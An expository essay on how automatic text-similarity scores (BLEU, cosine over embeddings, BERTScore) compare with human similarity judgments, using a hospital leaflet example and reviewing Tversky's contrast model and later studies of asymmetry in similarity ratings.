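# Embedding similarity, human similarity and automatic checks that meaning is preserved

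## How automatic scores compare two texts

Embedding similarity is a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a formula turns the two lists into one score. Engineers use these scores to search documents, remove duplicates, and check whether a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer keeps the intended meaning. The last use assumes that texts close in meaning have the same meaning, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Since the 1970s, psychologists have reported that people's similarity judgments can change with the order of the comparison and the reason for making it, two factors that don't affect most automatic scores.

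A check on meaning compares a candidate, the text being examined, with a reference, the text that serves as the standard. The reference is often one that a person wrote or approved. Both terms are common in machine translation, where *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed grading a program's output by its closeness to professional translations. A fuller evaluation could also consider the request that the model was answering, but embedding methods seldom do. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve embedding methods; eleven need a reference, and only two use the request or conversation that prompted the candidate.

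Suppose a hospital uses a language model to reword its patient leaflets, and wants a program to check every sentence before it goes to print. The reference is "Stop taking the tablets if you develop a rash." The model might produce any of these candidates:

- (a) a faithful rewording: "If a rash appears, discontinue the medication."
- (b) a version that omits the condition: "Stop taking the tablets."
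- (c) a version that adds a condition: "Stop taking the tablets if you develop a rash and a fever."
- (d) a one-word reversal: "Keep taking the tablets if you develop a rash."

A good check accepts the rewording and rejects the other changes. The omission would make patients stop a treatment for no reason. The added fever is more dangerous, because patients with a rash but a normal temperature would keep taking the drug. The reversal would lead the patients at risk to keep taking it too. Ideally, the check would also identify the error, since an editor has to restore missing text in one case and delete added text in another.

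### Counting shared words

The oldest scores still in wide use count words. BLEU computes the share of the candidate's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the reference. It counts a word at most as many times as the word appears in the reference, so "the the the the the the the", compared with "The cat is on the mat", scores 2/7 instead of 7/7. If the candidate is shorter than the reference, a brevity penalty lowers its score by multiplying it by e^(1−r/c), where *c* is the number of words in the candidate and *r* the number in the reference.

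Here is the single-word part of that calculation for the leaflet, whose reference has nine words.

| Candidate | Words shared with the reference | Share | After the brevity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) rewording | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| (b) omission | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| (c) addition | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (d) reversal | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The sentence that reverses the meaning ranks first, and the rewording, the only acceptable sentence, ranks third. Matching longer sequences puts the rewording at a greater disadvantage, because it shares only one two-word sequence with the reference ("a rash") and no three-word sequence.

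Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test collections. They wrote that it only needed to agree with human judges on average across a collection, and that its scores for individual sentences would often differ from the judges'. A hospital checking one sentence at a time can't average out these differences.

Researchers moved beyond word counts mainly because those scores handle paraphrase poorly. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a method that compares texts word by word through embeddings, gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first repeats two words from the reference and the second repeats only one. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's move from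 word counts to embeddings and then to LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade texts. Many evaluation tools still offer all three.

### From a sentence to an embedding

To convert a sentence, the program first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer based on the other tokens. By the last layer, "tablets" has a different vector in a pharmacy leaflet than in an advertisement for electronics. A final step, called pooling, reduces the token vectors to one for the whole sentence, usually by averaging them. Some models instead use the vector at an end-of-text marker. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a family of such models, which produce between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers per text, depending on the model's size.

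Averaging token vectors does not by itself give good similarity scores. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged the token vectors of BERT, a language model, and measured how closely the resulting ranking of sentence pairs matched the ranking from human ratings. On a scale where 1 means identical ranking, the mean over seven test sets was 0.55, below the 0.61 of an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The mean rose to 0.75 after they trained the model further on about a million sentence pairs labelled with their logical relation.

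This kind of training is now routine, though the details have changed. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as two rounds of contrastive training on top of a language model. Each round pulls together the embeddings of texts that belong together and pushes apart those of texts that do not. The first round uses a great many loosely matched pairs, and the second uses better pairs along with "hard negatives", which are wrong partners that closely resemble the right one.

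The training data determine which texts count as belonging together. The English data that Okada and colleagues used include search queries paired with relevant passages, and questions paired with their answers. A question and its answer do not mean the same thing, but training moves their embeddings closer together. This is consistent with OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*, which describes the distance between two embeddings as a measure of relatedness. Relatedness is useful for a search engine, but it is too weak a test for the leaflet because all four candidates are closely related to the reference.

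The model embeds each text separately. A cross-encoder instead takes both texts as one input and can compare the words of one with the words of the other, but it has to run once for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on 2019 hardware, whereas embedding each sentence once and comparing the results took about five seconds. The drawback of separate embedding is that the reference is embedded before any candidate exists, so the same list of numbers has to serve every later comparison, whatever its purpose.

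### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity compares the embedding vectors of two texts. It multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that only their directions affect the score. The score lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

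Suppose a reference text has the two-dimensional embedding (3, 4) and a candidate has the embedding (4, 3). The numerator of the cosine is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A candidate at (6, 8) is twice as long as the reference but points the same way, so it scores exactly 1. One at (4, −3) is at a right angle to the reference and scores 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. No single dimension has to correspond to anything a reader could name, such as "mentions a rash" or "is a prohibition".

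### Threshold checks

A threshold check accepts or rejects a text according to whether its similarity score passes a fixed value. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for evaluation tools that the company is now withdrawing, describes a check in which the developer supplies a candidate, a reference, a pass threshold and a choice of score, such as BLEU or the cosine between embeddings. Semantic caches also use a threshold. They store a chatbot's earlier answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026) tests such a cache at three widely spaced thresholds, equivalent to cosines of about 0.88, 0.75 and 0.60.

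A cosine similarity cut-off does not mean the same thing for every model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six common embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but a cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of them with one model and 84.5% with another. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above on the same scale. Depending on the model, 29% to 73% of the accepted pairs also had human ratings that high.

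Much of this can be corrected by fitting a rising curve for each model that converts its cosines into human ratings. When Tacheny did this, the share of good pairs at the same threshold was between 79% and 86% for every model. But a rising curve never changes the order of two pairs. If a model scores "Keep taking the tablets" above the faithful rewording, it will still do so after the correction, and no threshold can accept the faithful rewording while rejecting "Keep taking the tablets".

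Negating one of two similar sentences can raise their cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available" with a near-copy in which it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of the sentences is negated. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in a real check.

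### Entailment

Two texts can also be compared logically. One text entails another when the second must be true if the first is. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) uses the pair "John bought a novel yesterday" and "John bought a book". The first entails the second but not the reverse, because John might have bought an atlas, or bought the book on another day. Two texts can also contradict each other or be neutral. In a neutral example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), "The musicians are performing for us" leaves open whether the musicians are famous.

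Researchers who build entailment datasets usually don't require that the first text strictly guarantee the second. People who read that there are Algerians in Paris will conclude that there are Algerians in France, though the sentence doesn't say that Paris is in France. Korman and colleagues therefore define textual entailment by what a typical reader would be justified in inferring, and they argue that it varies with context. The strict definition is safer for drug instructions.

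An instruction is neither true nor false, so we have to read each version of the leaflet as a claim about what the patient should do. We then sort the candidates as follows.

| Candidate | Does the reference entail it? | Does it entail the reference? | What a good check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) rewording | yes | yes | accepts it |
| (b) omission | no | yes | rejects it and reports the missing condition |
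| (c) addition | yes | no | rejects it and reports the extra condition |
| (d) reversal | no, it contradicts it | no | rejects it as a contradiction |

Here the shorter text entails the longer one, because dropping a condition makes an instruction broader. A patient who must stop taking the tablets in any case must also stop when a rash appears. Dropping a separate piece of advice reverses the entailment. If the leaflet had read "Stop taking the tablets and call your doctor", it would entail "Stop taking the tablets". Knowing that a candidate left something out is therefore not enough to tell which text entails the other.

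The verdicts also depend on the leaflet having to serve every patient. For someone who already has a rash, the reference and the version without the condition give the same advice.

### The argument

The complaint that embedding scores compare texts in a way that people do not can be set out in steps:

1. Human similarity judgments are asymmetric: people may rate "a is similar to b" differently from "b is similar to a". The best-known account is the contrast model of the psychologist Amos Tversky, which weighs the features two things share against those that belong to only one.
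2. Human similarity judgments depend on the comparison context, that is, on the purpose, the question or the set of alternatives against which people compare two things.
3. The common automatic scores have neither property. They are symmetric, giving the same number when the two texts exchange places, and they take no account of why anyone is comparing the texts.
4. Therefore these scores misjudge whether a candidate preserves the meaning of its reference.
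5. These misjudgments matter when people rely on the scores to oversee AI systems.

The "therefore" in step 4 is a causal claim, but wording could also be the cause in the leaflet example, since the reversal overlaps with the reference far more than the faithful version does. Symmetry could cause errors with the omission and the addition, where one text entails the other but not vice versa. It can't explain why a check passes "Keep taking the tablets", because two texts that contradict each other do so in either order. Context matters for the patient who already has a rash.

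## Asymmetry in human similarity judgments

In the 1970s most psychologists who modelled similarity treated it as closeness in a space, much as embedding methods do now. They represented colours, tones or words as points and took the distance between two points to reflect how different people found them. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgments break the rules that any distance must obey. For a distance δ between items *a*, *b* and *c*, these rules, the metric axioms, are:

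- Minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0. Nothing is closer to an item than the item itself, and that smallest distance is zero for every item.
- Symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a). The distance is the same in both directions.
- The triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c). A detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

The angle between two embeddings satisfies all three.

Minimality implies that every item is equally similar to itself. But people recognise some pairs of identical stimuli as the same more reliably than others. In some recognition experiments, they mistake an item for a different one more often than they identify it correctly.

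Tversky used ordinary speech as evidence that similarity is not symmetric. People say that the son resembles the father, and that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom the reverse. Sometimes both orders make sense but mean different things. "A man is like a tree" suggests that he has roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that it has a life history. In "a is like b", *a* is the subject and *b* is the referent, and people tend to choose the more prominent or typical item as the referent.

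Tversky's example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The example doesn't strictly refute the inequality, because a rating scale has no natural zero, so a constant can be added to every distance. For example, distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it and keep the pairs in the same order. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (2013) describes how Tversky and Itamar Gati later avoided this problem. They assumed that distances along a line add up, which rules out adding an arbitrary constant, and found significant violations under that assumption.

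### The contrast model

Tversky proposed to describe each item by a set of features instead of a point. The features of a letter might be its strokes, and those of a country its size, politics and location. For any given task, he assumed, people draw up a short list of relevant features from the much larger number they know. If *A* and *B* are the feature sets of *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

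$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

The first term covers the features that *a* and *b* share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, which depends on factors such as intensity, familiarity and the amount of information. The weights θ, α and β are zero or positive and can vary with the task.

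Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. The first is that similarity depends only on the three sets. The second is that similarity rises when two items gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one, so E should look more like F than like I. The third, independence, is that the joint effect of any two sets on the ranking does not depend on what the remaining set contains. From these and two technical assumptions, he proved that some choice of *f* and the weights reproduces the ranking.

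To see when order matters, subtract the similarity of *b* to *a* from the similarity of *a* to *b*. The shared features cancel, which leaves

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,[\,f(B-A)-f(A-B)\,]$$

The difference is zero if the two weights are equal or if the two items' distinctive features are equally salient. Otherwise, similarity in the model is asymmetric. To predict the direction, Tversky added the focusing hypothesis that people attend more to the subject than to the referent, so α is larger than β. The less prominent item should then be judged more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

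*Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978) illustrates this with a toy train and a real one. Suppose the salience is 6 for the features they share, 2 for those only the toy has, and 6 for those only the real train has. Let θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

- Toy to real train: 6 − 0.6×2 − 0.2×6 = 3.6
- Real train to toy: 6 − 0.6×6 − 0.2×2 = 2.0

The real train has many features that the toy lacks, and these features count for more when the real train is the subject. If a researcher asks how similar the two trains are to each other, neither is the subject, and the two weights should be equal. With both weights at 0.4, the similarity is 2.8 in either order.

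Tversky also gave a version that always lies between 0 and 1, the ratio model:

$$S(a,b)=\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)}$$

Tversky's ratio model gives 6/8.4 = 0.71 when the toy train is compared with the real train, and 6/10 = 0.60 for the reverse. With α = β = 1, the model gives the share of the two items' combined features that both items have. With α = 1 and β = 0, it gives the share of the subject's features that the referent also has. If we treat words as features and the candidate as the subject, BLEU's single-word precision, before the brevity penalty, has this last form.

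The formula allows asymmetry in either direction, and the focusing hypothesis determines which. Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, makes this point against Tenenbaum and Griffiths, who fitted the ratio model into a Bayesian theory of generalization by setting α to 0 and β to 1. Those weights would make the real train more similar to the toy (0.75) than the toy to the real train (0.50), the reverse of what Tversky reported.

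In the leaflet example, with the candidate as subject, an added condition would lower the similarity more than an equally salient omission under the focusing hypothesis. That happens to suit the fever example, where the addition was the more dangerous error. But the model's weights reflect where people direct their attention, not how much harm an error could do.

Identifying the features is a more basic difficulty. Tversky acknowledged that any test of his assumptions also tests the researcher's choice of features. *On the similarity of features* (1988) argues that people pick out features by judging similarity in the first place, so nobody can list them in advance or independently of context. No such list exists for countries, so Tversky and Gati tested only the predicted direction of the asymmetry, and used people's opinions of which country was more prominent in place of a measured *f*.

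### The original experiments

Tversky and Gati chose 21 pairs of countries in which one seemed more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico, or Belgium and Luxembourg. When they checked these choices with a group of Israeli students, at least two thirds agreed on the more prominent country in nearly every pair. Another 69 students then chose between two sentences for each pair, such as "North Korea is similar to Red China" and the same sentence with the two countries swapped. In all 21 pairs, most preferred the sentence with the less prominent country as subject. For North Korea and Red China, 66 students chose the first sentence and 3 chose the second.

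People's preference for one wording doesn't show that the two wordings express different degrees of similarity. Two new groups of 77 students therefore rated the similarity of the same pairs on a scale from 1 to 20. For example, one group rated how similar the USSR was to Poland, and the other rated how similar Poland was to the USSR. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country was the subject (p < 0.01).

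It was also small, at 0.42 points. North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, and China's similarity to North Korea averaged 13.1. Of the 21 pairs, 15 went in the predicted direction. If order made no difference, at least that many would do so by chance about 4% of the time. Several pairs went against the prediction. The students considered West Germany more prominent than Austria, yet they rated West Germany's similarity to Austria at 15.6 and Austria's similarity to West Germany at about 15.2.

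If people weigh the subject's distinctive features more heavily, ratings of difference should show the opposite pattern. Two groups of 23 students rated how different the countries were. As predicted, their ratings were higher when the more prominent country was the subject, by an average of 0.63 points.

The researchers also used 16 pairs of geometric figures, in which one figure was either more regular or more complex than the other. Two groups of about 66 students each rated how similar the left figure was to the right one, with the positions reversed between groups. Ratings were again higher when the less salient figure was on the left, by 0.56 points.

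Tversky and Yoav Cohen also tested for asymmetry without using similarity ratings. They showed 32 people two block letters in quick succession, each for about a thousandth of a second against a noisy background, and asked whether the letters were identical. The participants knew one letter, the standard, in advance. In 19 pairs, one letter contained all the strokes of the other, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard was the fuller letter and in 12.4% when it was the simpler one. This effect is larger than in the ratings, and it doesn't depend on how people interpret the word "similar".

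Older data on Morse code show a similar asymmetry. In an experiment that Rothkopf published in 1957, 598 people heard two signals and said whether they were the same. Of the 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, 336 got more "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, 181 got more when the longer came first, and 38 were ties. But nothing in the experiment made either signal the subject of the comparison. Tversky inferred that the first signal was the subject because the results then fitted the model. The data therefore show that order matters, but they can't independently confirm the direction of the asymmetry.

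The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found asymmetries in how people compare items with prototypes, the most typical members of a category. People preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". She also fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place a second item at a distance that felt right. They placed it closer when the fixed item was the prototype, whether the items were colours, angled lines or numbers.

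Tversky wrote that symmetry seems to hold in many contexts and is "a useful approximation" in many others, though not a universal principle. Tversky and Gati described the effects they found as relatively small, and thought that models that assume symmetry could still describe similarity data well.

### Later attempts to reproduce the effect

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend the original finding but failed to reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals from 1 to 9. Some saw the pairs grouped by kind, and others saw them mixed with unrelated items such as tools and toys. Separate groups had agreed strongly on which country was larger or more populous and which animal was bigger or fiercer, so the model clearly predicted an asymmetry.

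No asymmetry appeared. When the country pairs were listed together, the average rating was 5.48 with the less prominent country as subject and 5.39 with the other as subject. In the mixed list, the averages were 5.48 and 5.52. The five country pairs from the original study showed no asymmetry either. Naming the feature, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?", also did not produce one.

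In the second experiment, 261 people rated 30 varied pairs, such as zebra and skunk or brain and computer. Some rated similarity and others difference, and half of them also listed the features they had in mind. These lists fitted Tversky's focusing hypothesis, that people pay more attention to the subject than to the referent. In the similarity task, people listed an average of 57 features per pair that belonged only to the subject, compared with 51 that belonged only to the referent. But order had no reliable effect on the ratings, so the greater attention to the subject did not produce the asymmetry Tversky predicted.

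When Aguilar and Medin asked which item was more prominent, an average of 70% of people agreed, compared with 92% for the countries in Tversky and Gati's original study. Their answers were also poor predictors of which item people preferred as the referent. Unclear prominence could explain why the second experiment found no effect, but it doesn't explain why the first found none, since people there agreed strongly about size and population.

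Sample size is another possible explanation. The original difference of 0.42 points would be about 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 9, and the first experiment had 84 raters, compared with 154 in the original. The second had more people in total but divided them among eight conditions. Experiments of this size could miss an effect that small, so their failure to find the asymmetry is better evidence that it is weak than that it doesn't exist.

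A third experiment did find an asymmetry. Aguilar and Medin selected the 12 pairs with the clearest difference in prominence, and each person rated both orders of a pair, one immediately after the other. The average rating was 4.22 with the less prominent item as subject and 3.97 with the more prominent one, and 9 of the 12 pairs went in the predicted direction. The researchers chose this design to draw attention to the order, but it may also have suggested to people that the two questions should have different answers.

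They also repeated a 1996 study by Catrambone and colleagues, which had reported a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries. Using the same countries and procedure, and groups of similar size, they found a difference of less than a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant.

*Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries* (Bowdle and Medin, 2001) reports the largest rating effect. Twenty students rated 32 pairs in both orders on a 20-point scale, this time with the questions in random order. The pairs included zebra and horse, motel and hotel, and $105 and $100. The average rating was 11.02 when the less prominent item was the subject and 9.84 when it was the referent.

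The next table shows each gap as a share of the scale's range. A positive gap is in the direction Tversky predicted.

| Ratings of similarity | Did each person rate both orders? | Gap in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, countries | no | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Tversky and Gati, figures | no | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries grouped together | no | 0.09 | 1.1% |
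| Aguilar and Medin, countries in a mixed list | no | −0.04 | −0.5% |
| Aguilar and Medin, 30 varied pairs, ratings only | no | −0.06 | −0.8% |
| Aguilar and Medin, 12 selected pairs | yes | 0.25 | 3.1% |
| Bowdle and Medin, 32 varied pairs | yes | 1.18 | 6.2% |

The two largest gaps come from the two experiments in which people rated both orders, which suggests that people are more likely to distinguish the orders when they see both. But the studies also differ in their materials, so the design alone may not explain the larger gaps.

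Other studies have found asymmetry in only some comparisons. *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre* tests whether people's ratings of how different two sounds are depend on which sound comes first. Of six sets of pairs, only the set that paired recordings with artificially transformed sounds showed an asymmetry. People rated the two sounds as more different when the transformed sound came first. Tversky's model predicts the opposite if recordings are the more prominent sounds and the first sound is the subject, as he assumed for Morse code.

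In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), people rated how similar the relation between two words was to the relation between two others, with about 50 ratings for each order. The ratings for some comparisons changed significantly when the order was reversed. A reader who sees "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run" may take each pair as a state and something people in that state would rather not do, so the relations match. A reader who sees "exhausted : run" first may think that running causes exhaustion, and then find that the relations don't match because smiling doesn't cause anger. Here the order changes which relation the reader looks for, whereas in the contrast model the features stay the same and only their weights change. Researchers have since repeated the country experiment with language models in place of people, as in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity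 Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024).

### Explanations that keep similarity symmetric

Even a reliable difference between the two orders wouldn't show that similarity itself is asymmetric, because something else in the task could produce it. Psychologists and linguists have proposed several possible causes.

Lila Gleitman, Henry Gleitman and colleagues (1996), in *Similar, and similar concepts*, attribute the asymmetry to sentence structure. They reproduced Tversky's pattern with 20 words that people consider symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". If *a* equals *b*, then *b* must equal *a*, so an asymmetry between two sentences with "equal" can't come from the word's meaning. The asymmetry with "similar" could also come from something other than the word's meaning.

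Their explanation is that English grammar gives the two nouns different roles. The subject names what the speaker is locating or describing, and the other noun names the landmark. "The bicycle is next to the building" sounds natural, whereas "The building is next to the bicycle" sounds odd, even though the two are equally near each other. In *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates*, Gleitman and Partee (2020) report that one person made sense of a garage being next to a bicycle by imagining a big statue of a bicycle with a little garage on wheels going round it.

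The 1996 study used made-up words to separate the effect of grammar from knowledge of the things compared. Twenty people read "The zup is similar to the rif" and said which of the two was more important, more famous, older or bigger. They tended to choose the rif, so position in the sentence alone was enough to make one thing seem more prominent. On a scale from −1 (always the zup) to +1 (always the rif), the preference was 0.45 for importance and 0.38 for fame.

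Gleitman and Partee conclude that Tversky's asymmetry was an illusion created by putting a symmetrical word into an asymmetrical sentence. This explains well why 66 people preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China", since most would choose the larger country as the landmark. It explains the letter results less well, because those participants pressed a key to say whether two letters were identical, without reading a sentence that compared them.

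Nosofsky's account from 1991 can cover the letters as well. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, summarises it: the measured closeness of item *i* to item *j* is

$$p(i,j)=F[\,s(i,j)+r(i)+c(j)\,]$$

Here *s* is a symmetric similarity, *r* and *c* are biases of the individual items, and *F* is any increasing function. A familiar or well-formed item can attract responses whatever it is compared with, which makes the data asymmetric even though the similarity between the two items is symmetric.

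The contrast model turns out to be a case of this. If the salience of a set of features is the sum of its parts, then *f*(A−B) equals *f*(A) minus *f*(A∩B), and the model becomes

$$S(a,b)=(\theta+\alpha+\beta)f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A)-\beta f(B)$$

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one item. In the train example, the toy has a total salience of 8 and the real train 12, so the toy's similarity to the real train is 1.8×6 − 0.6×8 − 0.2×12 = 3.6, as before. Because the same numbers fit both, we can't use ratings of this kind to distinguish a person for whom similarity is asymmetric from one for whom it is symmetric but who also responds to how prominent each item is.

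Johannesson tested a simpler version with one prominence value per item, which multiplies a symmetric similarity by the referent's prominence divided by the subject's. Six people rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. The model's average error in describing their ratings was 0.04, against 0.15 for a model that ignores order. But the prominence values came from the same ratings, and when both models were used to predict held-out ratings, the advantage disappeared once more than about 15 of the 72 were missing. With so few people, this shows little more than that item biases can describe such data.

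In *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, Bowdle and Gentner (1997) argue that people prefer the order that tells the listener more. A comparison carries information from the referent to the subject, so people should choose the more informative item as the referent. To test this, they wrote pairs of short stories in which one story was more coherent than the other. In one coherent story, a monk spills his dinner, is dismayed because he regards wasting food as a sin, and fasts for a week. The less coherent version might leave out the reason for the fast. When 48 students chose between "Story A is like Story B" and the reverse, they made the more coherent story the referent 76% of the time.

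The coherent stories might have had more distinctive features, in which case the contrast model would make the same prediction. Bowdle and Gentner therefore added two irrelevant sentences to one story in some of the pairs. This gave it more distinctive features without making the plot more coherent, and it had no effect on the preferred order. But when sentences that contradicted the plot appeared in the coherent story, the preference for it as referent fell from 71% to 54%. These results count against the contrast model as an explanation of preferred order. They don't directly test its predictions about ratings, because nobody in these experiments rated similarity.

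Bowdle and Medin also found that people preferred the prominent item as the referent for both "similar" and "different". If people chose the order that makes a statement most true, they would reverse it for differences and prefer "China is different from North Korea". The result fits the idea of a landmark better than the idea that people seek the order with the highest similarity.

The researchers also asked a separate group how similar the two items were to each other. These ratings averaged 11.42, close to the 11.02 when the less prominent item was the subject and well above the 9.84 when the prominent item was. People seem to have used the prominent item as a landmark even when the question gave them no direction. Bowdle and Medin suggest that the gap between the two orders arises because people adjust their idea of a less familiar item towards the landmark, which makes the two seem more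 alike. On this view, order affects perceived similarity by changing how people think of one of the items, not by reweighting a fixed list of features.

### How strong the first premise is

The first premise of the argument against embedding scores was that people may rate "a is similar to b" differently from "b is similar to a". This can happen. People have clear preferences about which item to use as the referent, and these preferences have held up across countries, figures, animals and stories. The effect on ratings is much weaker, ranging from nothing to about 6% of the scale, and has been easiest to find when the same people rate both orders.

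The stronger claim, that similarity itself is asymmetric, is still disputed. The contrast model can explain the original results, but so can symmetric similarity combined with the effects of sentence structure or with biases towards particular items. The confusions between letters are the best evidence that order matters beyond the wording of a question, but an item bias could also explain them.

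An asymmetry of a few percent could change the order of two candidates with nearly equal scores, but it is far too small to explain a high score for a leaflet that tells every patient to stop taking the tablets. The experiments also measured people's impressions, such as whether Austria is more like West Germany than West Germany is like Austria, whereas an editor has to catch errors such as a missing condition that changes what patients should do. People could rate similarity symmetrically and still treat an omission and an addition as different errors.

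## Symmetry and direction in automatic scores

The third step of the argument against embedding scores is that the common automatic scores stay the same when the two texts are swapped. Cosine similarity is symmetric in this way because swapping *u* and *v* only changes the order of multiplication, both in each product *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ and in the product of the two lengths in the denominator. The dot product, which is the numerator alone, is symmetric for the same reason.

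This holds only if the program embeds a text the same way on either side of the comparison. If it uses one model for references and another for candidates, or adds an instruction to one side only, swapping the texts changes their embeddings and can change the cosine. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) uses "asymmetric" in a different sense, for tasks in which the two texts differ in length, structure and wording, such as matching a short query to a long passage. A model can do well at such a task and still compare texts with a symmetric cosine.

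BLEU isn't symmetric. Its single-word part was 0.29 with the full leaflet sentence as the reference and "Stop taking the tablets" as the candidate. With the two swapped, it is 0.44, because four of the candidate's nine words now match and the brevity penalty no longer applies. ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, is also directional in its basic form, which measures the share of the reference's word sequences that appear in the candidate. The premise is therefore right about cosine but wrong about these older word-count scores. BERTScore is less clear-cut, because it computes two directional scores and then combines them.

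### How BERTScore works

BERTScore skips the pooling step that reduces a sentence to one embedding. It keeps a vector for every token and computes the cosine between each token of the reference and each token of the candidate. Every token is then paired with its closest partner in the other text. Let the reference have tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and the candidate tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₗ. The three scores that Zhang and colleagues define are

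$$P=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(x_i,y_j)\qquad R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(x_i,y_j)\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, *P*, is the average similarity between each candidate token and its closest match in the reference. It falls when the candidate contains something the reference lacks. Recall, *R*, is the same average taken over the reference's tokens, and it falls when the candidate leaves something out. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low.

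BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each one with the most similar token in the other text even if that token is already paired. Both occurrences of "a" in "if you develop a rash and a fever" can therefore pair with the single "a" in the reference, which BLEU's limit on repeated words would prevent. But the token vectors depend on the rest of the sentence, so even identical words seldom have a cosine of exactly 1.

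Unrelated words rarely score near 0, and raw BERTScores occupy a narrow part of the possible range. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues average the score over a million pairs of random sentences to get a baseline *b*, then replace a score such as *R* with (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). This rescaling doesn't change which candidate ranks higher.

### Precision and recall as Tversky's ratio model

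The three scores correspond to three settings of Tversky's ratio model, which divides the features two items share by those shared features plus weighted distinctive ones. To see this, suppose that identical words match perfectly and all other pairs of words have a similarity of 0. Let *A* be the words of the candidate, which is the subject, and *B* those of the reference, and let *f* count words. Precision and recall are then

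$$P=\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+f(A-B)}\qquad R=\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+f(B-A)}$$

Precision is the ratio model with α = 1 and β = 0, and recall is the model with α = 0 and β = 1. Putting both into the formula for F1 gives

$$F_1=\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\tfrac12 f(A-B)+\tfrac12 f(B-A)}$$

which is the model with both weights at ½, and therefore symmetric.

The leaflet sentence and its shortened version share four words, and the full sentence has five more. The table gives the scores for this pair in both orders. The score in the last row gives more weight to the subject's distinctive features, as Tversky's focusing hypothesis does.

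| Score | α | β | Short version is the candidate | Full sentence is the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| F1 | ½ | ½ | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ratio model with more weight on the subject | ¾ | ¼ | 0.76 | 0.52 |

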